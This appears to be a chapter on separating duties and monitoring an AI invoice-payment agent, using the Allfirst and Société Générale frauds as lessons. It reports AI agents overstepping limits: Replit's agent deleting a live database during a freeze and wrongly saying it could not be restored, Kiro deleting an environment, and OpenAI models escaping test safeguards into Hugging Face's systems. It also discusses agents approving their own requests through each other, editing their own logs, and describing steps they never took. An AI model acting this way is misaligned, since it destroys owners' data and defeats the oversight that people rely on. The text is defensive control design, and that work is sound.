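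Giving the checker different information looks more promising. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, cites a study by Zheng, Li, Yao and Long in which models that voted on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that even the same model can catch its own errors under these conditions because a checker can concentrate on one claim and take steps the agent skipped, such as looking up a source or repeating a calculation. If the agent misread a blurred scan as $9,100, a checker that reads the same scan may misread it too, but one that starts from the purchase order will find $1,900 there. The firm should have the payment system fetch the purchase order, because an agent that retrieves the wrong one will also mislead its checker.

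Fixed rules in ordinary software share none of a model's blind spots. A rule that payments may go only to the account on file gives the same answer whichever model proposed the payment and however persuasive the supplier's letter is. When Jing asked three language models to judge the same cases repeatedly, their judgments agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. Under Jing's rules, 30.8% of test attacks still succeeded until operating-system restrictions cut that to 7.7%. Such rules also block some legitimate tasks, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that someone has to specify them exactly. It is easy to write a rule for a 2% difference from the purchase order, but hard to write one for unusual haste in a request. The firm can use rules to check the account, the amount and duplicate invoice numbers, and a model to check the wording of letters.

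The last option is to have a person read a sample. A person has knowledge that the models lack, but it helps only if she pays attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to less than 90%. This result reflects how people perform when they click through prompts more than what a careful reader could catch.

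Sampling catches few errors. If one wrong payment gets past both checkers every four days and a person reads 20 random payments a day, she will see about three of them a year. The sample is more useful for detecting that a checker has stopped working, for example because it has begun approving everything. Kwon points out that automated reviewers can appear more accurate by discarding doubtful findings, since nobody counts the real errors among them. Likewise, a firm that looks only at whether its checker's alarms were justified will favor a checker that raises very few, so someone also has to read payments that the checker approved.

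### Who owns the checker's instructions

An AI checker usually compares a suspicion score with a threshold. Suppose it scores each payment from 0 to 100 and holds any that score above 30. The firm judges the agent's owner partly on paying suppliers promptly, so when suppliers complain about late payments, the owner raises the threshold to 60. The checker now holds far fewer payments, even though the agent and its mandate have not changed and the log still shows that the checker reviewed every payment.

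The same thing can happen if the agent's owner adds a line to the checker's instructions telling it to ignore missing purchase orders from a particular supplier. The agent's owner and builder should therefore be able to propose changes to the checker but not make them. Whoever controls the agent's payment limits should also control the checker's threshold, and changes to the checker's instructions need the same independent test and approval as changes to the agent.

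People quickly loosen rules on their own work. In June 2026, for example, the share of Claude Code users with standing approvals was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's automated check now ignores the broadest of these approvals while the check is running. Most of the users were probably tired of interruptions, and an accounts department behind on its invoices will feel the same pressure to loosen its rules.

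The organization also needs to keep the agent away from the checker. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. The payment system should choose the checker and send it the payment for review, and the agent should not be able to edit the checker's instructions or memory.

### Which duties an AI checker can hold

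A checker that corrects a payment becomes a second maker, and nobody has checked its correction. The correction may also make things worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the success rate of GPT-5.5's programs by 18.1 percentage points, but when GPT-5.5 reviewed and revised Claude's programs, they did worse than without a review. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) likewise found that AI reviewers sometimes overturned correct decisions, and concluded that designers must decide when a reviewer may overrule the agent. For payments, the safest rule is that the checker may hold a payment but never change it, because a payment held by mistake is usually only late.

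| Duty | Can an AI checker hold it? |
|---|---|
| Read every payment and hold doubtful ones | Yes |
| Release small payments to known suppliers | Yes, if fixed rules check the account and amount and a person reads a sample |
| Release a payment that the checker or a rule has held | No, a person decides |
| Approve large payments | No, but it can read them before the approver does |
| Approve new suppliers and changes of bank details | No, a person calls the supplier |
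| Approve the agent's deployment, its limits or changes to the checker | No |

Whether a second AI can be the checker is most debatable for small payments, which the mandate already lets the agent make without approval. A checker that misses half of the agent's mistakes would still stop the other half, so the firm gains by adding one as long as it doesn't relax its other controls because of it.

One missed error in a large payment or in bank details can cost more than a year of small errors, and these items are few enough for a person to read properly. None of the studies above measured checkers on real payments, so a firm that wants to give its checker more of these duties should first test it on mistakes the agent has made. Even a good result would not justify letting the checker approve its own instructions.

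## Separating access, credentials and records

Under the firm's rules, the engineer who builds the invoice agent may not approve its payments. But if an administrator gave her an approver's role during testing and forgot to remove it, the payment system will accept her approval, because it checks only her account's permissions. Likewise, if an AI checker's account can edit payments, only the checker's instructions keep it from doing so.

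The firm has to turn its table of incompatible duties into permissions. For each pair that needs static separation, an administrator lists the people who hold both duties, counting any duties they hold through the accounts of agents they control. Someone then tests the permissions by logging in as an engineer who should not be able to approve payments and trying to approve one for one dollar. If the payment goes through, the permissions do not enforce the separation.

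### Three ways for an agent to log in

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login. If an agent that handles invoices uses a clerk's login, it can do whatever the clerk can do, including work that has nothing to do with invoices. The log shows only the clerk's name, so nobody can tell from it which of them sent a payment to a fraudster. Sharing the login does prevent the clerk from approving the agent's payments, because the payment system treats the two as a single maker. But if the approver also lends the agent her login to clear a backlog, the agent can make a payment under one name and approve it under the other.

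The second option is a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. Firms often let several programs share one. Suppose one agent creates supplier records, another pays suppliers and a third files documents. Their shared account needs all three sets of permissions, so any of the agents can create a supplier record and pay that supplier. The log shows the account but not which agent used it. If the filing agent malfunctions, changing the password also stops the payments, so staff will hesitate to change it. Microsoft warns in its guidance on agents that shared secrets erase accountability and make access slow to revoke.

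In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a system they deployed to check the identity of consumer credit applicants. The lender's procedures for granting access assumed that each user was an employee with a job description. Nobody had a way to limit a credential to one agent's task, so the agents got service accounts by default that could do far more than any single task required. Access reviews later found permissions that no role justified. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, but most firms' access procedures also assume that users are employees.

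The third option is to give each agent its own account, with a named owner and only the permissions its task needs. Microsoft, which sells software for managing such accounts, recommends this. The advice is sound because an administrator can then tell from the log which agent acted and can cut off one agent without stopping the others.

The log still needs a second field for the person who asked the agent to act. The login system should fill it in, because the agent could get the name wrong or copy it from a misleading message. The payment system should allow only actions that both the agent and that person are permitted to take, so that a clerk who isn't allowed to release payments can't do so through the agent. For a scheduled overnight run, the log should name the person who set the schedule.

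Permissions also tend to grow. In an example from Microsoft, a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick to set up. The agent's job then expands to fixing the problems it finds, and the team grants it broader permissions than intended instead of redesigning the role. One remedy is to keep the everyday role small and add permissions for a limited time. If the firm sends all its payments at 4 p.m., the invoice agent may need payment permission for only ten minutes a day.

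### Agents that pass authority to other agents

Under its mandate, the invoice agent may not hand work to another agent. Suppose the firm relaxes this rule so that a second agent can read scanned invoices. The easiest way to do this is to give the second agent a copy of the first one's credential, but then the second agent can also send payments when it only needs to read scans.

The usual rule is that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. It should also pass on only what the task requires. If *P*₀ is the set of things the first agent may do, *P*₁ the set for the agent it calls, and so on, the rule is

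*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

No agent in the chain can then do anything the firm did not allow the first agent to do, and no credential can outlast the one above it.

Preventing agents from passing on more authority than they hold is not enough to enforce numerical limits. If an invoice agent with a payment limit of $400,000 a day passes its authority to ten other agents, each with the same limit, those ten can together pay out $4 million a day. The payment system has to count all the agents' payments against a single $400,000 limit.

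The rule doesn't make a checker independent either, so the payment system, not the invoice agent, should still choose the checker. If the agent that creates suppliers and the agent that pays them both lend their credentials to the same helper, the helper can both create a supplier and pay it. For each task, the helper should instead get a new credential that expires when the task ends.

Microsoft recommends that every system check permissions again when it receives a request, instead of trusting the agent that coordinates the work. In the invoice example, the payment system would refuse a payment request from the scan reader even if the invoice agent had forwarded it.

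Delegation also makes it harder to tell who decided what. In the deployment Guda and colleagues describe, one agent could retrieve documents that influenced a decision that another agent assembled. US law requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the actual reasons, so the lender had to know which documents had mattered. Internal auditors found logs of the agents' tool calls, but nobody could trace them to individual cases. Guda and colleagues concluded that the main evidence to record was the messages between agents, and that a single case number should be enough to reconstruct a decision. The invoice firm can do the same by attaching the invoice number to every message, tool call and payment.

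Someone also has to review the chain as a whole. The person who approves the agent's deployment should approve a list of which agents may pass which tasks to which others, and the administrator should issue credentials only for the connections on that list. Each month the monitor can trace a few payments from the original request to the bank to check whether any agent did more than its task required.

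This works only for agents that the firm controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share and none can control as a whole. The firm can't review the agents behind a supplier's sales agent. But it can deny the sales agent any credentials, so that the agent can only submit an invoice, which the firm checks like any other.

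### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an application with an agent made by the software company Replit. According to The Stack, he posted on July 18 that the agent had deleted his entire database during a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

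Replit used a single database for both experimental and live data, and the agent could write to it. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two databases. The freeze existed only in the instructions, which the team repeated eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr concluded that nobody could have enforced a real freeze on Replit's system at the time.

Lemkin restored the data himself after the agent told him that he could not, Fortune (2025) reports. The agent also produced a confession, which news reports emphasized, saying that it had "panicked" and ignored its instructions. The confession is weak evidence of what happened, because it came from the same system that had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. A database log would have been much better evidence.

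Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development and live data automatically. Replit now gives each published application its own live database, with a different address and password from the development database. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent can read live data only through a copy it can't change. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user publishes the application. Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

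This would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, but it has limits. The user who approves the changes is often the one who asked the agent for them, so no second person is involved. An application may also use a database from another company, with a login that the user has stored in Replit. Replit's restriction may not protect that database.

### Amazon and the Kiro coding tool

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, stopped working after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported this from four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, those people said that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The Decoder also reports that the AI tools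 had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody else had to review the change.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says the interruption was brief and resulted from user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second AWS outage involving AI tools, which Amazon says never happened.

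Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. For segregation of duties, though, the two accounts differ less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon blames a misconfigured role but doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says that Amazon also described the employee's permissions as broader than expected. If Kiro worked with that employee's permissions, it could do whatever the misconfigured role allowed. The separation between AWS's services and regions held and kept the damage small.

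Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which customers use. Its statement does not specify whether a second engineer reviews each change or only the grant of access. An access review limits what an agent can do, but the reviewer may never see the agent's plan to delete an environment. Amazon also said that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026), so the requirement is narrower than some reports of its AI rules suggested.

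A separate dispute concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. In both disputes, Amazon blamed people and permissions instead of AI. Even if Amazon is entirely right, a firm must still restrict what an agent can do with an employee's permissions, because if those permissions contain a mistake, the agent can act on it before anyone notices.

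### What US banks changed in 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened access for their in-house AI agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped testing safeguards and gained access to systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

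Four people told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and keeping test systems apart from those used in daily operations. Two also said that banks were bringing agents into the programs that manage employees' identities and access. Only one described limits on how long an agent can keep working, measures to keep passwords and records out of its reach, and backup plans in case a bank has to shut an agent down. These last three measures may therefore be less common.

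Limiting an agent's running time makes sense even if few banks do it yet. If the invoice agent has to stop every hour, it makes about 50 payments at its normal pace before someone can check them. A malfunctioning agent could make far more, so the firm would still need its limits on amounts.

An agent that can edit the ledger can make a wrong payment look right, whether or not anyone intended it to. Keeping records out of the agent's reach prevents this. A bank in Baltimore lost money after a human trader falsified records.

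### Allfirst's confirmations and prices

Unlike Barings' Singapore office, Allfirst had separate people in its front, middle and back offices. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the bank, still hid losses for about five years. The losses had reached $691.2 million when Allfirst and its owner, Allied Irish Banks, discovered them in February 2002. The *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002), by Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group, explains how he hid them. The investigators described their findings in the report, often called the Ludwig report, as preliminary because they had only 30 days and Rusnak refused to speak to them.

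Rusnak lost money by betting that the Japanese yen would rise. To hide the losses, he recorded fake currency options, contracts that give the buyer a right to trade currency at a fixed price in return for a fee. He entered them in pairs, so that Allfirst appeared to sell one option to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and buy another from the same bank for the same fee, and no cash had to move. The option Allfirst had supposedly sold expired the same day and disappeared from the books, while the one it had supposedly bought lasted for weeks and appeared as a valuable asset. As each of these expired, Rusnak replaced it with another.

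The back office was supposed to confirm every trade with the other bank, which would have exposed the scheme. At first Rusnak forged the confirmations. After September 1998 he mostly stopped, because he had apparently persuaded the employee responsible that these pairs didn't need confirming. No cash changed hands, and the employee would have had to call Asia in the middle of the night. The employee later said a meeting in early 2000 had approved skipping these confirmations, but the investigators could not verify this, and the practice had begun well before then.

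In August 2000, internal auditors tested whether the back office was confirming trades. Only one of the 25 transactions they picked was a currency option, and it was real. About half of the 63 currency options on the books were false, so checking a second option would have raised the chance of finding a false one from about 50% to 75%.

The prices used to check Rusnak's results also came from Rusnak. In 2000, an analyst in the middle office was designing a spreadsheet to collect exchange rates automatically from Reuters. Rusnak said he needed the rates to monitor his risk and suggested supplying them from one of his files. The rates then went from his Reuters terminal to his personal computer, and then to a database that all three offices used.

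That July, an analyst in a separate risk group wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure." She asked why the back office didn't get the rates independently, and learned that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a data feed. In the spring of 2001, she and her successor examined the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, got their rates through his computer. The back office did not start using a protected source until October, 14 months after her first warning.

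Even then, nobody checked whether Rusnak had altered the earlier prices. The internal auditors were reassured because his current prices matched the market. He had manipulated prices to stay within his loss limit, and seems to have stopped in April 2001, around the time the risk group obtained the spreadsheet. When a firm discovers that someone could have altered its evidence, it needs to recheck existing evidence as well as protect new evidence.

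Rusnak also supplied figures for the bank's calculation of his risk. On 52 of the 58 days that the investigators sampled, these figures included fictitious late trades that made his position look smaller. Comparing the late trades with the next day's records would have exposed them.

The $10,000 feed alone might not have ended the fraud. The investigators considered the missing confirmations the most critical failure and did not think any single weakness explained the whole loss. But delay allowed the hidden losses to grow from $89.8 million at the end of 1999 to $300.8 million a year later and $674 million by the end of 2001.

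The fraud ended within days of the back office contacting the other banks. In late January 2002, a supervisor found 12 trades without confirmations and had a back-office employee call the banks in Asia. The banks either had no record of the options or did not trade such options. Rusnak then produced 12 written confirmations, which he had made on his computer and kept in a file labeled "fake docs". The back office thought they looked false and insisted on confirming by phone. Rusnak did not come to work the following Monday. He later pleaded guilty and agreed to serve seven and a half years in prison, the Las Vegas Sun reported.

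The investigators also found shared passwords and poor control of remote access. US banks are expected to keep traders from trading for two weeks a year, but Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on vacation. Suspending his login would have enforced the rule.

### Keeping the evidence out of reach

Allfirst's middle and back offices checked Rusnak, but largely with information he supplied. To avoid this, a firm should not let an agent, its owner or the engineer who builds it supply or edit the evidence used to check the agent. To find out whether the steel arrived, the monitor should look in the warehouse's own system, not at a delivery record that the agent attaches.

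Under this rule, the agent or its owner can still explain a payment. The monitor can use the explanation to decide where to look, but she has to check it against another source, as Allfirst's back office eventually did by phone.

The agent's log needs the same protection. The software that runs an agent often stores the log as an ordinary file on the same computer, so an agent with a tool for editing files may be able to change its own history. The log is safer if the payment system and the agent's software immediately send each entry to a separate store, where nobody can change or delete it. If the owner thinks an entry is wrong, he can add a correction.

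An administrator can usually erase even a protected log, so that person should have no other duties involving the agent. Entries can also be numbered so that a missing one leaves a gap, but numbering won't reveal a payment that was never logged. To find such payments, the monitor compares the log with the bank statement. If the statement lists 400 payments and the log lists 399, one payment took a route that the firm doesn't know about.

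A log entry should contain enough to reconstruct the action. Microsoft's list of what to record includes the agent's identity, the role and permissions it used, what it did and to which record, the person it acted for, the time, and a number that links related entries across systems. A log of only the model's replies looks complete but is useless in an investigation.

### A checklist for access and records

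An administrator should be able to revoke an agent's access quickly, and the firm should test this before an emergency. Many systems issue a temporary token when an agent logs in. Disabling the account prevents a new login, but the old token may keep working until it expires. If that takes an hour, the invoice agent can make about 50 more payments after an administrator disables its account.

Regular access reviews find permissions that nobody remembered to remove. If such permissions arise at random times, each one lasts an average of six months with annual reviews and about six weeks with quarterly reviews. The reviewer should take the list of permissions directly from each system, since a list from the agent's owner would break the rule about evidence. She should also group accounts by the person who controls them and review each group as a whole.

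| Question | A good answer for the invoice agent | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues its credentials? | An administrator who does not build the agent, approve its payments, keep its records or monitor it | The builder tries to create a credential or add a permission |
| Who can revoke them? | The administrator or a deputy, at any hour. Anyone may stop the agent in the meantime | Revoke access during a quiet hour and time how long the payment system takes to refuse a one-dollar payment |
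| Who can write to the log? | The payment system and the agent's software can add entries. The agent, its owner and its builder can't change or delete any | Try to delete a test entry from each of their accounts |
| How often does someone review access? | Every three months, and whenever the agent's tools, tasks or owner change or someone with access leaves | Pick five permissions and ask which clause of the mandate requires each one |

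## Monitoring the agent and following up alerts

Permissions limit what an agent can do, and a protected log records what it did, but neither helps much unless the person monitoring the agent reads the log, notices an odd payment and finds out what happened. At the French bank Société Générale, staff noticed oddities in one trader's work dozens of times, and he still cost the bank €4.9 billion.

### How Jérôme Kerviel hid his trades

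Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Société Générale desk in Paris that traded turbo warrants, options that end once a price crosses a set level. He was supposed to offset the risk of the warrants he sold, and his whole desk was allowed at most €125 million of market exposure at the end of each day. From 2005 he also bet on whether shares and stock indexes would rise or fall. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by the bank's own inspectors, explains how he concealed the bets.

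He used false trades to offset his real ones. If he had bought €1 billion of index futures, for example, he would record a false sale of the same size, and the bank's systems, which measured the difference between purchases and sales, would show almost no risk. The inspectors found 947 false trades of this kind and another 115 entered in matched pairs to hide profits and losses. On March 1, 2007, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, creating a false loss of €22.7 million to offset a real profit.

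Nobody outside the bank would confirm a false trade, so Kerviel canceled each one before anyone asked for confirmation and replaced it with another. He chose trades with distant start dates, because banks confirm those only a few days before they begin. He also gave the other party as "pending", or named a subsidiary whose records the bank compared with its own only once a month. The inspectors also found nine false accounting adjustments. Staff checked adjustments only at the end of the month, and six of the nine lasted three days or less.

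Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody directly supervised the desk from January 12 to April 1. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of its monthly results, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main portfolio. His hidden position in German index futures grew from about €850 million in late January to €5.6 billion at the end of March.

The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading. He compared the desk's net position with its limit, as he was supposed to, but the false trades kept the net position low. He did not look through the database of trades that the desk entered each day. The inspectors concluded that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

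Kerviel's position passed €30 billion in July 2007. He closed it by the end of the year with a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between January 2 and 18, 2008, he bought €49 billion of index futures, more than the bank's capital. The bank sold them over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew about and accepted his bets, but French courts found that he had acted without the bank's knowledge. In March 2014 the country's highest appeal court upheld those findings and his three-year prison sentence, but overturned an order that he repay €4.9 billion, according to JURIST's *France top court jails ‘rogue trader’ Kerviel, overturns fine* (2014). A court in Versailles held the bank accountable under civil law in 2016, while Kerviel remained the only guilty party under criminal law, according to Ouriemmi and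 Gérard's *La responsabilisation de la Société Générale* (2017).

### How many alerts there were

Accounts of the case give different numbers of alerts. The inspectors counted email exchanges in which someone in a control function raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. The table in their interim findings, which the bank published in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), adds up to 75. By May they had revised the list to 74. Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016) still gives 75. A trade-press article on the interim findings, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, gives 93, but the interim report contains no such count.

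Of the 74 alerts, 39 had a direct link to the fraud and might have exposed it if somebody had investigated further. Another 25 had an indirect link, and the inspectors could not connect the last 10 to the fraud.

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff failed to follow a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. But most procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies, which Kerviel helped them do by canceling or changing the trade or offering an explanation. In June 2007, accounting staff found that the bank's books and its subsidiary's differed by €1.1 billion on one set of trades and €0.5 billion on another. They asked the operations division about it, as the procedure required, and accepted the answer that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty. They didn't tell their superiors, because no rule required it.

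The team that monitored market risk raised 25 of the alerts and attributed them to recurring problems with recording trades in the bank's computers. That was a reasonable guess for any one alert, but it became less reasonable each time the same trader's name came up. Few people were in a position to notice the repetition because the alerts were spread over about a dozen teams. Between June 2006 and January 2008, the bank as a whole had an alert roughly every eight days, while the average team had one about every three months. In July 2007 alone, ten alerts reached at least seven teams. Société Générale later conceded that its controls were divided among separate departments and didn't show what was happening across the bank.

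The bank could also have found the position by tracking cash, as Barings could have. Kerviel's futures required deposits with a broker, which sent the bank a daily statement listing the amount for each account. One account served only Kerviel's main portfolio. From April 2007 that portfolio accounted for about a quarter of the deposits his division owed the broker's Frankfurt office, and in early November it accounted for 60%. The team that received the statement was responsible for covering the total, but it never analyzed the separate accounts and didn't know one of them was Kerviel's. A monthly breakdown of the cost went to a manager five levels above him, who was too senior to study it in detail.

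Kerviel even helped the bank answer an outside inquiry about his own trades. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about them, and its second letter mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. According to the Paris criminal court's judgment (Tribunal de grande instance, 2010), Kerviel supplied the substance of the answers, including two drafts of the first reply. Eurex found neither reply satisfactory and was preparing a third letter when the bank discovered the fraud.

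### The trading assistant

In their May 2008 report, the inspectors suspected Kerviel's trading assistant of collusion but had not been able to question him. The Tribunal de grande instance records that French investigating judges charged the assistant in August 2008, that he denied any deliberate involvement, and that the case against him was dismissed. Even an entirely honest person in his job would have been a poor check on Kerviel.

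He worked in the operations division, which was independent of the traders, and was supposed to do the first checks on Kerviel's results and positions. He also entered trades at Kerviel's request, including almost 15% of the false ones, so he was expected to check some trades he had entered himself. When a colleague asked him about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel and passed on the explanation unchanged.

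France's Banking Commission reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. Among other failings, it found that the units that made trades were not strictly independent of those that validated them, and that the bank had devoted too few resources to its controls.

### Eleven days of questions and one phone call

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had eight false trades on the books that listed the bank's subsidiary as the other party. In early January he changed the other party to a small German broker. On January 7 the risk department's daily report showed an enormous exposure to that broker. A colleague asked Kerviel about it the next day, and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. He canceled the trades on January 9. The alert disappeared from the daily report, and on January 10 the risk department considered the problem closed.

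But the accounting division had received a copy of the data on January 8, before Kerviel canceled the trades. It used the copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and on January 15 the eight trades turned up again. Staff spent the next three days exchanging emails and questioning Kerviel, who named a different bank as the real counterparty and forged a message from it. At a meeting on Friday evening, a manager offered to call that bank. He called on Saturday, January 19, and learned that the trades were fictitious.

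Staff had been asking Kerviel about these trades for 11 days. If they had regularly asked the other party instead, they would probably have caught him much sooner. If the bank had required an outside check on one alert in ten, chosen at random, the chance of checking at least one of the 39 directly linked alerts would have been 1 − 0.9³⁹, or about 98%. On average, the first check would have come at the tenth alert, which dates from April 2007, shortly after the position reached €5.6 billion. Many of the false trades named no outside party to call, but discovering that would also have been informative.

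### Rules for the monitor of an agent

The simplest lesson is to watch gross amounts as well as net ones. The net position is total purchases minus total sales, and the gross position is total purchases plus total sales. A real purchase of €49 billion and a false sale of €49 billion give a net position of zero and a gross position of €98 billion.

Expected refunds can likewise make an invoice agent's spending look smaller than it is. Suppose the agent pays out $390,000 in a day and enters $140,000 of expected refunds in the ledger. The net figure is $250,000, an ordinary daily total for small invoices. But if the refunds never arrive, the firm has spent $390,000. The monitor should see both the gross and net totals, and she should count a refund only when the money reaches the bank. The payment system should apply the $400,000 daily limit to the gross total.

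Gross totals raise more false alarms, since a busy day with many genuine refunds also produces a high total. They also take work to build. Four months after the discovery, Société Générale's controls on gross amounts still did not work properly across the bank, and its checks on canceled trades did not yet cover all bonds and similar products, according to Davies (2008), in *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

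The monitor also needs a list of every payment that the agent canceled, changed or resubmitted, with a copy of the original. Most of these will be innocent corrections, but she is looking for patterns, such as one supplier whose payments the agent keeps canceling and re-entering. An alert must stay open even if the payment that triggered it is removed, because a person or agent that wants to avoid questions will try to remove the payment. An honest agent may also remove it if instructed to clear errors quickly.

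Some checks should happen at unpredictable times, because a month-end check will never find a false entry that exists for only three days mid-month. A check on one random working day each week has a 60% chance of finding an entry present for three of that week's five working days.

The monitor should get an explanation for an alert from someone other than the party whose actions are in question, and should close the alert only after confirming the explanation through a record or person that neither the agent nor its owner controls. Asking a clerk who works with the agent is not enough if the clerk gets the answer from the agent.

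Only the monitor should be able to close an alert. The owner can add a comment, and other software can attach evidence, but the alert stays open until the monitor records what she checked and what she found. Wrongly closing an alert can hide a loss, so someone outside her team should reopen a few closed alerts each month and repeat the check.

Finally, the firm should keep all alerts about its agents on one list, whichever team receives them. For example, in the same week a supplier might complain to purchasing about a missing payment, the bank might query an account number with finance, and the AI checker might hold an invoice. Each team might deal with its own problem in five minutes without learning of the others. If the list groups alerts by supplier, agent and the person behind the request, the monitor can see that all three concern one supplier.

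### What to compare the agent's work with

Alerts catch only the problems somebody anticipated, but reconciliation can find others, provided the second record comes from a different party. The bank's statement, the log and the ledger can all match even when an invoice was misread, so the monitor also needs the comparisons below.

| What the monitor compares | With what | What she can find | What she can miss |
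|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment on the bank's statement | The purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record | Overpayments, and payments for goods that never came | A false order with a false delivery record |
| The account that received the money | The details that the supplier confirmed by phone | Diverted payments | A false supplier whose own number is on file |
| A month's payments to a supplier | The supplier's statement of what the firm owes and has paid | Duplicates, missed payments and refunds still due | Anything that a dishonest supplier wants to hide |
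| Refunds in the ledger | Money that arrived at the bank | Refunds that exist only in the ledger | Refunds that nobody recorded |

Ordinary software can make the first, second and fourth comparisons every day and send the mismatches to the monitor, as long as the agent's owner and builder can't edit the matching rules. The agent makes about 4 wrong payments a day, so about 4 go out before the monitor looks if the comparison is daily, and about 84 if it is monthly.

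Suppliers' statements take more effort because somebody has to request them. The monitor might ask 20 suppliers a month, including some of the largest, some whose payments were canceled or changed, and the rest chosen at random so that nobody can predict which ones she will ask. She should write to an address that the firm had before the agent began work, and the replies should come directly to her.

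An agent's explanation that supports its payment adds almost nothing to the monitor's evidence, although asking for one is much quicker than checking the payment independently. The model writes its explanation from the same material it used for the payment, so it will probably repeat any misreading. It may also describe steps it never took.

The same caution applies if the person investigating an alert uses an AI assistant. The assistant can save her time by looking up the purchase order and the bank statement, but if it questions the agent and summarizes the reply, she gets the agent's own account secondhand, as Kerviel's colleague got Kerviel's.

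### Stopping the agent without the owner's consent

Anyone who sees payments going wrong is allowed to stop the invoice agent, but an employee may hesitate to stop a colleague's project. The agent's owner will usually prefer to keep it running, because he believes in the project and the firm judges him on paying suppliers promptly. The mandate should therefore state that the monitor may stop the agent without asking him, and that she will not be penalized if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. She has to tell him at once so that clerks can take over urgent invoices.

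The person monitoring the agent also needs a way to stop it without relying on its compliance, because the agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. A switch in the payment system that blocks all the agent's requests would work. She should be able to use it from her own account, at night and when the owner is unreachable.

For severe alerts, the firm can set a deadline after which the monitor must stop the agent. OpenAI introduced such a rule in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who respond to the company's most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the activity to continue.

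For payments, even 30 minutes may be too long. At its normal pace, the invoice agent sends about $16,000 in small payments in half an hour, and a malfunctioning agent could use up the rest of its $400,000 daily limit. Suppose a half-hour stop costs $200 in staff time and late payments, and failing to stop a genuine fault costs $16,000. Stopping immediately is then worthwhile if more than one in 80 severe alerts is genuine.

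| Alert | What the monitor does first |
|---|---|
| The bank's statement shows a payment that is not in the log | Stops the agent |
| The agent attempts something its mandate forbids, such as changing bank details | Stops the agent |
| Several payments go to one new account within an hour | Stops the agent |
| Canceled and changed payments rise to three times their usual number | Checks a few with suppliers, and stops the agent if she can't explain the rise within 30 minutes |
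| One payment is $300 more than its purchase order | Leaves the agent running and checks the payment |

The owner should not be able to restart the agent. The monitor first records what caused the alert, and then the person who approves deployments decides whether to restart the agent. That person should read every open alert about the agent before approving a restart, including those that other teams raised, because a repair may fix only the part of the problem that one team knew about.

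### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI learned this from a July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of internal cybersecurity tests and into Hugging Face's systems. The incident led US banks to tighten their agents' access. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

A team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation, closed the weaknesses they had found and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. On July 19 a security alert led to a wider investigation, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

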